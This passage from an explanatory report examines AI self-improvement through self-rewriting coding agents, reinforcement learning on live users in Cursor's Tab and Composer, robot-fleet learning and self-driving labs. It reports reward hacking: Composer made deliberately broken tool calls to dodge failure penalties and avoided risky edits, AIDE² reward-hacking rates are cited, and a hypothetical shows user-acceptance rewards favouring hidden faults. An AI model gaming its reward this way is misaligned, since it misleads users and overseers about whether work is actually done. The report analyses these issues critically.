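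The calculation leaves out two effects that could be larger. AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models, so a new Gemini model may improve the search by much more than a slightly cheaper training run does. AlphaEvolve also frees engineers for other work, since tuning the kernel took days instead of months. Google could also find many such savings at once. The 0.017 therefore covers only one channel, not Google's research as a whole. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate.

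### The test for a better improver

For gains to compound strongly, the search itself has to get better, which is what Chen and colleagues' swap test checks. Let G(I, S, B) be the gain on a hidden test when an improver, I, works on a starting system, S, with a budget, B. A new improver, I₁, is better than the old one, I₀, if

G(I₁, S, B) > G(I₀, S, B)

on average over several starting systems and repeated runs. Neither improver should have practised on the starting systems, and the budget must include every model call and every hour of computing.

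An experiment can show recursion only if the starting system is itself an improver and the hidden test measures how well the resulting system improves other systems. An agent that has become better at speeding up kernels would pass the ordinary test on kernels, but it might be no better at rewriting agents.

*Frontis-MA1* reports a partial version of this test for machine-learning engineering, the work of building and tuning models. It varied the language model and the search program separately on a benchmark held out from development. With the search program fixed, a specially trained model raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 50 to 70 per cent. With the model fixed, a better search program raised it from 20 to 50 per cent. Each change made the system better at improving other programs, but the comparison doesn't show that the new model or search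 program would be better at producing its own successor.

### Searches that change AI components

Several projects have applied program search to AI itself. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched for better model designs, training data and learning algorithms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, use search to rewrite an agent's code.

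| System | What the search could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | One training file, including the model's design and settings | Data, evaluation, software packages, five minutes per run |
| ASI-Evolve, design task | The attention layer, which combines information from different parts of a text | Limits on computing cost, test procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its tools and way of working | Language model, archive rules, choice of parents |
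| AIDE² | The code of a machine-learning research agent | Split between public and hidden tests, dollar budget per evaluation |

Autoresearch is the simplest of these. The agent edits the training file, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it goes back to the previous version, as Data Science Dojo explains. Because the agent keeps only one current version, it discards a change that would improve the score only in combination with a later one.

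Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that applying all 20 to a larger model sped up its training by 11 per cent. Testing the changes on a larger model was a useful check because the agent had used the same validation score hundreds of times to choose them, and some might have helped only a small model in a five-minute run.

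This experiment did not make the agent better at making improvements, since its own code and instructions stayed the same. In a post that Garry's List quotes, Karpathy suggested comparing the research progress of different prompts and agents. That comparison would be the swap test if each run had the same starting file and budget.

### ASI-Evolve and its 0.97 points

ASI-Evolve adds a library and an analyser to the basic search. The library holds about 150 notes from 100 research papers, and the language model consults it before proposing a design. In the analyser step, a language model reads the full experimental output and writes a short report for later rounds.

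The goal of the design task was an attention layer whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. The search started from DeltaNet, an efficient layer designed by people. Testing a layer requires training a model, so Xu and colleagues tested in stages. They first trained models with about 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers), then 340 million for the promising designs, and finally 1.3 billion for five selected designs. Over 1,773 rounds, 105 designs beat DeltaNet at the 340-million-parameter stage.

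On average, the best of the five finalists scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a leading human design. But the search had used eight of the 14 tests in that average to choose designs.

| Gain over DeltaNet, in points | Best ASI-Evolve design | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tests used in the search | +1.52 | +0.71 |
| Six held-out tests | +0.25 | −0.13 |
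| All 14 tests | +0.97 | +0.34 |

Most of the gain thus comes from tests that the search had already used. The design still beats Mamba2 on the held-out tests, but only by a quarter of a point. Choosing the best of five finalists after seeing their results also inflates the gain somewhat. The average finalist gained 0.56 points over all 14 tests, and the weakest gained 0.07. It's unclear whether the new layers would be as fast as the best human-designed ones, because the search didn't write the low-level chip code that determines their speed.

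The other two tasks produced larger gains. ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning training text, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text scored 3.96 points higher across 18 benchmarks than one trained on the original. It searched for a better reinforcement learning algorithm in another 300 rounds. The best one it found raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one set of contest problems from 67.5 to 80 per cent.

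ASI-Evolve showed some signs of learning from its own experiments. About 38 per cent of all its designs drew mainly on earlier rounds rather than on the library or new ideas, compared with 45 per cent of the 105 successful designs. This doesn't show that it became better at improving designs, since later rounds also started from better ones. A proper test would give one copy of the system the accumulated reports and another an empty archive, then set both to work on a new problem.

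Xu and colleagues ran something close to a swap test between different systems. They gave ASI-Evolve and two other search programs the same language model and similar prompts, and asked each to pack 26 circles into a square. ASI-Evolve improved fastest and reached the highest scores. It was the best improver of the three on this problem, but people had designed the differences between the programs. Running the same comparison between an early and a late version of one system would be much more informative.

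### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of those kept so far, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agents' changes included more precise editing tools and a step that makes several attempts at a problem and chooses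 the best.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20 per cent. The final score came from 200 problems. With that many, chance typically moves a result by 3 or 4 points, so luck can't explain most of the 30-point rise. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

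The agents also beat the original on benchmarks they were not developed on. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original's 20. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

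Zhang and colleagues argue that a better coding agent is also better at improving agents, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. They tested this with a second run in which the original agent made all the changes, even after it had produced better agents. Performance in this run rose at first but soon levelled off well below the full system's, which is evidence that the full system's later agents were better at making improvements.

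This comparison still falls short of the swap test because the two runs had different archives after the first few rounds, so the later agents were also working on different starting systems. An agent that makes several attempts at each change probably also uses more model calls per round, so equal numbers of rounds would not mean equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by giving the first and last agents the same code to improve and the same amount of money to spend.

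An agent's own score may also poorly predict how well its descendants will do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore picks agents by an estimate of their descendants' performance, called clade-level metaproductivity (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). It got better results than earlier self-improving agents and used less processor time. This selection rule comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve, although people still designed it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents lets the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

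Weco AI published its AIDE² results on 14 July 2026 and called them the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites an inner agent, which does machine-learning research by searching through possible programs. The system ran for eight days without human help, tried 100 rewrites of the agent and rejected about 90 per cent of them. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the resulting agent beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

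LLM Switchboard reports a gain of 0.053 on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning contests. The p-value was 0.0024, so if the rewriting had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 comparisons. The rate of reward hacking also fell, from 63 to 34 per cent. Because the budget per evaluation was fixed, the gain can't be explained by the new agent spending more on each problem.

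Of these four systems, AIDE² has the best evidence of a better improver in the ordinary sense. Its inner agent's task is to improve machine-learning programs, and it got better at this under a fixed budget. But the contest scores don't measure how well the inner agent rewrites agents. To show recursion, Weco would have to let the improved agent run the outer loop and compare it with the original outer loop, giving both the same starting agent and the same budget.

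## Learning from use in deployed software and robots

Program search needs a scoring rule written in advance, and for most kinds of work nobody has written one. A system in everyday use can get its score from what happens next. For example, a programmer keeps a suggestion or deletes it, and a robot gets a box closed or fails to. The system keeps getting these results as long as people use it.

### The era of experience

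In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that data from AI systems' own actions will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's models. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They say that AI companies have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human text that could improve a strong model. Imitating people also can't produce what no person knows yet, such as a new theorem. A fixed method for generating artificial training data falls behind as the model improves, whereas a system's own attempts get more advanced as the system improves. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which generated far more proofs than people had given it.

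They expect future systems to differ from chatbots in four ways. A health assistant, for example, would learn from one long stream of experience, following someone for months instead of answering a question and forgetting it. It would act and observe for itself, for example by reading data from the person's watch. Its rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from measured consequences such as sleep and resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. It would also plan from experience, using a learned model of the world to predict how a recommendation would change the person's sleep.

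The argument depends most on grounded rewards, which are based on the results of actions. If an expert rates advice before anyone has tried it, a system trained on those ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting results, such as how a cake tasted after they ate it.

Many measured signals are available, but it is hard to choose which ones to reward. An assistant rewarded for the user's hours of sleep could score highly by recommending sedatives. Silver and Sutton suggest using another network to combine signals to suit the user's goal and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They admit that this guarantees nothing. Their proposal also brings back some of the weakness they wanted to remove, because a user may be satisfied with bad advice.

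Another objection is that reinforcement learning may not carry over to tasks without a clear right answer. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* noted that reasoning models had improved greatly in mathematics but not necessarily in knowledge or creative work. Many settings give no score at all. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026) notes that most websites, for instance, don't show an agent whether it has succeeded. In the study, an agent instead learns from unscored consequences by trying an action, seeing the page or error message that follows, and training to predict it. Across eight environments, agents that learned from their own actions in this and similar ways did better than agents trained only by imitation. This supports the claim that experience contains useful information, but these agents also started from human examples, as did every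 deployed system described below.

Physical experience is also slow to collect. Silver and Sutton note that nobody can finish a drug trial overnight, and that such delays may naturally slow self-improvement. If the rest of their argument is right, experience should overtake human data first in software, where it is easier to collect.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

The code editor Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' reactions to these suggestions.

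In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if its chance of acceptance is above one in four. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance and -0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

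To raise the average reward, J, Cursor uses a method called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. The left side gives the direction in which to change the parameters. The right side is an average over real suggestions, so Cursor can estimate it from its records.

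The estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions for the same amount of work. Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This is useful because bad suggestions are distracting, but once the model withholds every bad suggestion, it can improve further only by writing better code.

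### Training an agent on live work

In March 2026 Cursor reported that it had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version.

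Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Because the comparison used real work, it is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but the gains were small.

Live use also supplies only part of the training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the next version started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, and then went through large-scale reinforcement learning designed to imitate the Cursor environment closely. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person using it is much harder, so live training adds the real user behavior that the simulation lacks.

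### What goes wrong when users provide the score

Composer found ways to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded attempts in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

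Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than on a benchmark, because real users want their work done. That seems right when the agent visibly does less, but it is much less reassuring when the work looks finished and contains a fault the user hasn't noticed.

Suppose a model can write either correct code that looks unfamiliar or familiar-looking code with a hidden fault. Users accept the correct code 60 per cent of the time and the faulty code 70 per cent of the time. Under Tab's simplified reward, the correct code earns 0.35 on average and the faulty code 0.45, so training favours the faulty code. More users wouldn't help, because their data would only give a more precise estimate of how often code is accepted, rather than how often it is correct.

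GitHub had a milder version of this problem with its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began optimising for the amount of code that users accept and keep, among other measures. This catches suggestions that people accept and soon delete, but it can miss faults that take months to appear.

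A fast loop has difficulty using delayed results. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. If Cursor learned of a fault after three weeks and released a version every five hours, it would have released about 100 newer versions by then. It would have to trace the fault back to one edit, and the lesson would be about a model it had long since replaced. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete piece of work.

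Privacy also limits the data. The most informative examples are users' own code and their reactions to changes in it. Companies with the most sensitive code have the most reason to withhold it, so the model would learn mostly from everyone else. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training each version only on its own organisation's data would keep the data separate, but each would learn from far fewer people.

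### How a robot learns from its attempts

Robots get far less feedback than Tab, so they have to learn more from each attempt. The robotics company Physical Intelligence compares its method in *π∗0.6* (2025) to learning a trade, where someone shows you how, corrects your mistakes and then leaves you to practise. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the specific task.

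*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that then begins. The robot attempts the task while the system records its camera images and movements. In some attempts an expert takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, which adds a recording of how to recover. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and resets the scene. The company then retrains the model and puts the new version on the robots.

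A mark for the whole attempt doesn't show which movements were good. A separate network therefore learns to predict how many steps remain until success, treating failure as a very large number. It judges a stretch of movement by its advantage, which is the number of steps it saved:

advantage = steps expected before − (steps taken + steps expected after)

If the network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120 more, the advantage is 200 − (50 + 120) = 30. If it instead predicts 180 more at that point, the advantage is −30. The system labels each stretch "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, but always labels expert corrections "positive". The policy trains on all the stretches with their labels, so it can learn from failures without copying them. During use, it always receives the "positive" label.

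Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, so a better policy improves the next round only through the data it collects. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way prevented drift.

For folding varied laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had learned from demonstrations alone. Final success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. In one test, a robot made espresso for 13 hours.

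Two experiments ran the loop for two rounds. In the T-shirt experiment, four robots made 300 attempts per round without corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly increased speed. Together they raised throughput by 50 per cent. In the box-assembly experiment, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains compound.

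More recently, Physical Intelligence developed a method that improves a robot's delicate movements after minutes or hours of practice. It adjusts a small add-on policy instead of the whole model.

### Pooling experience across a fleet

Robots that share a policy can all learn from one another's attempts. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 robots and eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves and making tea. Four hours of practice produced about 60 robot-hours of data, including some human corrections. The policy then scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.76 for a model trained only on demonstrations.

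Reinforcement learning on stored data produced more than half of that gain, raising the score to 0.88 before live practice began. Live practice helped most on the four long tasks, raising their average score from 0.79 to 0.91. These tasks usually take three to five minutes, and the final policy completed them 23.75 seconds faster on average than the model trained on demonstrations.

The 0.91 is an average score over the steps of each task, with half marks for a step that was imperfect or needed a second try. It is not the share of tasks completed. For example, a robot with an independent 91 per cent chance of getting each of six steps right would complete the whole task only 57 per cent of the time.

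In a larger trial in October 2026, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience*) had 96 robots put a phone and its accessories into a box and close it. People had trained the starting policy with demonstrations and corrections, but from then on they only marked results, reset the scene and watched for safety. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before it ended. It searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, then trained the policy more often on what the successful robots had done around those moments.

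The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent in one day, measured over 120 test attempts on two robots that had not supplied training data. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75 per cent of the time. The final test had two failures, so the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 6 per cent, far below the original 20.8 per cent.

With the same practice time per robot, a fleet of 16 reached 86.7 per cent success, while a fleet of eight ended up worse than its starting policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the smaller fleet had too few successes to cover its different failures. When they trained the 16-robot version on randomly chosen successful attempts instead of searching for similar moments, success fell to 64.2 per cent, also below the starting level. Choosing what to learn from therefore mattered at least as much as having more robots.

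### How much experience a fleet can collect in a year

The table estimates a year's supply by assuming 250 days like the 96-robot run. That run lasted 6.88 hours, excluding the lunch break, for a total of 660 robot-hours. On average, 65 robots were carrying out an attempt at any moment, and the fleet completed 9,834 attempts.

| 96 robots for one year | Robot-hours |
|---|---|
| Running day and night without a pause | 841,000 |
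| Same working day as in the trial, 250 days | 165,000 |
| Time actually spent on attempts | 112,000 |

The fleet would spend about 13 per cent of the year practising and make roughly 2.5 million attempts. Tab handles that many requests in about nine minutes.

The robots lose the most practice time to the limited length of the working day, in large part because they need supervision. People have to mark every result and put the phone and its accessories back. During the trial, about 31 robots were idle at any moment, only about one of them because of a fault. If each of the other 30 needed one person's attention, the site would need 30 people at a time, and several shifts of them to run day and night. The real number could be lower, since some robots may have been waiting for a person to become free. Automatic resets and reliable automatic scoring would probably add more practice than sturdier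 robots would.

The trial had nine hardware faults, or one per 73 robot-hours. At that rate, there would be about 2,250 a year. Half lasted eight minutes or less, though one lasted 72 minutes. Wear matters more over a year than over a day, and a single day of data can't show how quickly joints and grippers wear out.

The attempts also become less informative as the robots improve. At the starting success rate, 9,834 attempts would include about 2,050 failures, compared with about 160 at the final rate. Since this method uses failures to decide what to practise, a fleet that kept packing the same phones would soon have little left to learn. New failures would come from new objects and workplaces, which people would have to set up.

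### When the data flywheel slows down

A product or robot fleet whose use produces data that improve it, which brings more use, is a data flywheel. Its loop gain is the product of two quantities:

g = (improvement from one more unit of data) × (extra data attracted by one unit of improvement)

The first quantity usually falls as data accumulate. When a company estimates something by averaging n independent measurements, the variance of its error is proportional to 1/n. Going from 100 to 200 measurements lowers 1/n by 0.005. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds 100 times as many measurements but lowers 1/n by only 0.00005, a hundredth as much.

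*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) describes an economy where data help firms grow and larger firms generate more data. This feedback makes increasing returns dominate in the short run. In the long run diminishing returns take over, because more data add little to estimates that are already precise. Veldkamp told Columbia Business School that even a perfect forecast has a finite value, so data can bring only a finite benefit.

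This argument applies to data a company uses to improve its predictions or decisions, but it doesn't establish the same limit for data that help the company invent something, such as a better way to train robots. Revenue from users also pays for computing power, which could improve the next model more than the users' data do.

Even when returns in accuracy are diminishing, a small gain can be worth a lot of money. Raising a robot's accuracy from 98.3 to 99.9 per cent adds only 1.6 percentage points, but it cuts failures from about one in 60 attempts to one in 1,000. That could decide whether the robot needs a person standing nearby.

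The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020) that data from customers give a company a lasting lead only under certain conditions. The data must add a lot to the product's value, keep adding to it for a long time and go out of date slowly. Rivals must also find it hard to obtain similar data or to copy the improvements. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a competitor's thermostat soon does just as well. More data can stay valuable for much longer in driver-assistance systems, because they have to handle rare situations.

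Cursor's lead in code completion looks fragile by these standards. Cursor's training method needs users' reactions to the current model, so last year's are of little use. A rival with a similar number of users could collect equally good data within days, although attracting those users might take years.

Robot fleets are closer to the driver-assistance case, because physical practice is slow to collect and rare failures matter. But after earlier training by people, the policy Yu and colleagues trained needed only one day of fleet practice to reach 98.3 per cent. A competitor with 96 robots and the same method might do the same for a single task. A lasting lead would more likely come from years of varied work at many sites, and no published trial has tested a fleet on that scale.

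## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice. The software has to choose well because a laboratory may be able to run only a hundred experiments on a problem, while a robot fleet can repeat one task thousands of times a day. Most self-driving laboratories search for a recipe, such as the mixture of chemicals or the furnace temperature that gives the most product.

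### How the software picks an experiment

*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the usual method. The laboratory first runs a few experiments, and a statistical model uses the results to predict the outcome of every other recipe and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and robots run the recipe with the highest score. Instruments then measure the outcome, and the software updates the model before choosing again.

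The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. So its predictions are fairly certain near recipes the laboratory has tried and very uncertain far from them.

A common selection rule is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting zero whenever the recipe falls short:

EI = (μ − y_best) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_best) / σ

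Here μ is the predicted result, σ is the prediction's standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty, and y_best is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A recipe can score well because its predicted result is high or uncertain.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent and the software has three candidates:

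| Recipe | Predicted yield, μ | Uncertainty, σ | z | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| B | 68 | 8 | −0.25 | 2.29 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.00 | 0.83 |

The laboratory tests B, even though B's predicted yield is below the current best. A would almost certainly add about two points. B has a 60 per cent chance of adding nothing, but a 7 per cent chance of adding ten points or more. If B yields 66 per cent, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the laboratory probably tests A next. If B yields 78 per cent, A is no longer worth testing, and the search moves to recipes near B.

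A language model can also choose the experiments. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation on a simple task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to reproduce the light absorption of each of three target mixtures. Each run had 48 attempts of about five minutes each. Claude saw only variables called x and y, so it couldn't use what it knew about colours. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 attempts. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 attempts for the first two and never matched the third.

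Some of Claude's lead probably came from its first attempts. The Bayesian program spent its first 12 attempts on random mixtures, whereas Claude began with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids. After that, Claude needed 5 more attempts on the first target and 18 on the second, while the Bayesian program needed 9 and 22. Each method was run only once per target, so luck may explain part of the remaining difference.

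### The A-Lab and its 36 compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave the lab 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, models trained on recipes from about 24,000 publications proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them in a furnace and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which helps identify the crystals in a sample from the pattern of X-rays they scatter.

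If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program proposed new recipes, using chemistry rather than expected improvement. It recorded which pairs of substances had reacted and avoided intermediate compounds that had little energy left to react further. For example, the first recipes for one calcium iron phosphate stalled at two such intermediates. A different combination of starting powders led to an intermediate with almost ten times as much energy left to drive the last step, and the yield reached 75 per cent.

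Over 17 days, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Thirty of the 36 came from the recipes modelled on the literature, so the feedback loop added six compounds. It also improved the yield of three others.

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Other researchers questioned whether the compounds were new and whether X-ray diffraction alone could identify them. In response, the *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. It also removed one compound because it was in the training data. The team rechecked the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36. The remaining four were inconclusive because known substances could have produced similar diffraction patterns.

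The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. It also counts a compound as made even if the sample contains prominent by-products. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that a robotic laboratory can work out how to make a compound it has no recipe for, but weak evidence that it can discover new materials, especially since people and a database of calculations supplied the targets.

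### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger experiment, in which the language model GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The laboratory adds DNA encoding the protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients, to an extract from broken-up bacteria. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the amount from its brightness.

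GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells, with each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. Software checked that the equipment could carry out the design, robots ran it, and GPT-5 received the results and designed the next plates. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. Only two plates had fundamental design errors.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The table shows where the saving came from. The cost of a litre of the new mixture and both figures for other ingredients are calculated from the published costs per gram.

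| | Previous record | Best new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |
| Cost per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| Part of that cost for ingredients other than extract and DNA | about $144 | about $80 |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

A litre of the mixture cost 23 per cent less and produced 27 per cent more protein. About $330 of the roughly $390 saved per litre came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, but Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both amounts, and GPT-5 varied only the other ingredients. GPT-5's main contribution was therefore to find mixtures that produced more protein despite containing less extract and DNA.

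People also helped beat the protein cost benchmark. Buntz (2026) notes in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also switched to a better DNA template and improved the extract. To separate these effects, the team could have rerun the early mixtures with the new extract, or had an ordinary Bayesian optimiser design some of the plates.

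The result was also rather specific to the test protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test could detect only six of them.

### New chemical reactions in 2026

Two projects at the chemistry company Molecule.one went further by letting AI propose what to study. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that drug chemists use to join two kinds of molecule, and suggested that mild oxidants would improve it. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes two rounds totalling 10,080 reactions, in which the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11. People wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and made minor corrections to the procedures.

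The second project used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, an article from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, gives the timetable. Work began on 2 October to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the parts on either side would join. The AI had an idea within three days, and on 12 October it planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Most of them failed because two of the starting substances were incompatible, which neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed. One experiment without the troublesome substance worked. The team built a second series of 96 experiments around it, and 37 produced the desired compound. By 1 November the team had confirmed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

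This is perhaps the clearest recent example of a useful loop, because the first plan was mostly wrong and the results showed how to fix it.

### How many experiments a good planner saves

None of the protein or chemistry projects shows how many experiments the AI saved, because none ran the same search with a different planner. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that did make such comparisons. It uses the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments the baseline needs to reach a given result divided by the number the planner needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100.

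Sorting their 33 values by baseline gives a less tidy picture:

| Baseline | Number of values | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 |
| Grid or other evenly spread design | 6 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 |

Evenly spread designs do badly because they fix the experiments in advance. A grid with five settings for each of four variables has 625 experiments, and a planner that learns would soon drop most of them. People are harder to beat because they also learn from results and already know some chemistry. The two comparisons with people are weak evidence, though, because one had only a single variable to optimise and the other tested random choice instead of a planner that learns.

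A better comparison tested 50 expert chemists against a Bayesian optimiser on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average. It went on to find the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

The speedup also depends on the target result. One project compared two ways of finding tough mechanical structures, a planner and a grid of 600 designs. The planner was 18 times as fast at matching the grid's best design. When the target was instead the best design the planner had found within a time limit, it was 56 times as fast.

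The planner's advantage over random choice usually grows with the size of the search space. Suppose good recipes occupy a fifth of the range of every variable. Random choice then needs about 5 tries to find one when there is one variable, 125 when there are three and 15,625 when there are six. If the planner needs 15 experiments per variable, its acceleration factors are 0.3, 2.8 and 174. Real problems are less regular (the factor of 100 came from one with only four variables), but Adesiji and colleagues found that the factor tended to rise with the number of variables.

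Most of these values come from replaying old data or from simulations. Only seven of the 33 come from running both searches as new physical experiments.

A high acceleration factor also doesn't mean a high loop gain. A planner that needs a sixth as many experiments on every problem is very useful, but its gains compound only if work on one problem helps with the next. The A-Lab gets some of this benefit by keeping its record of reactions between targets. In one case, Szymanski and colleagues had 72 possible experiments for a new target. The A-Lab's record already included a reaction that turns one starting powder into another when heated, so the lab could skip a third of the experiments, but it still failed to make the compound.

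### Where the time goes in one cycle

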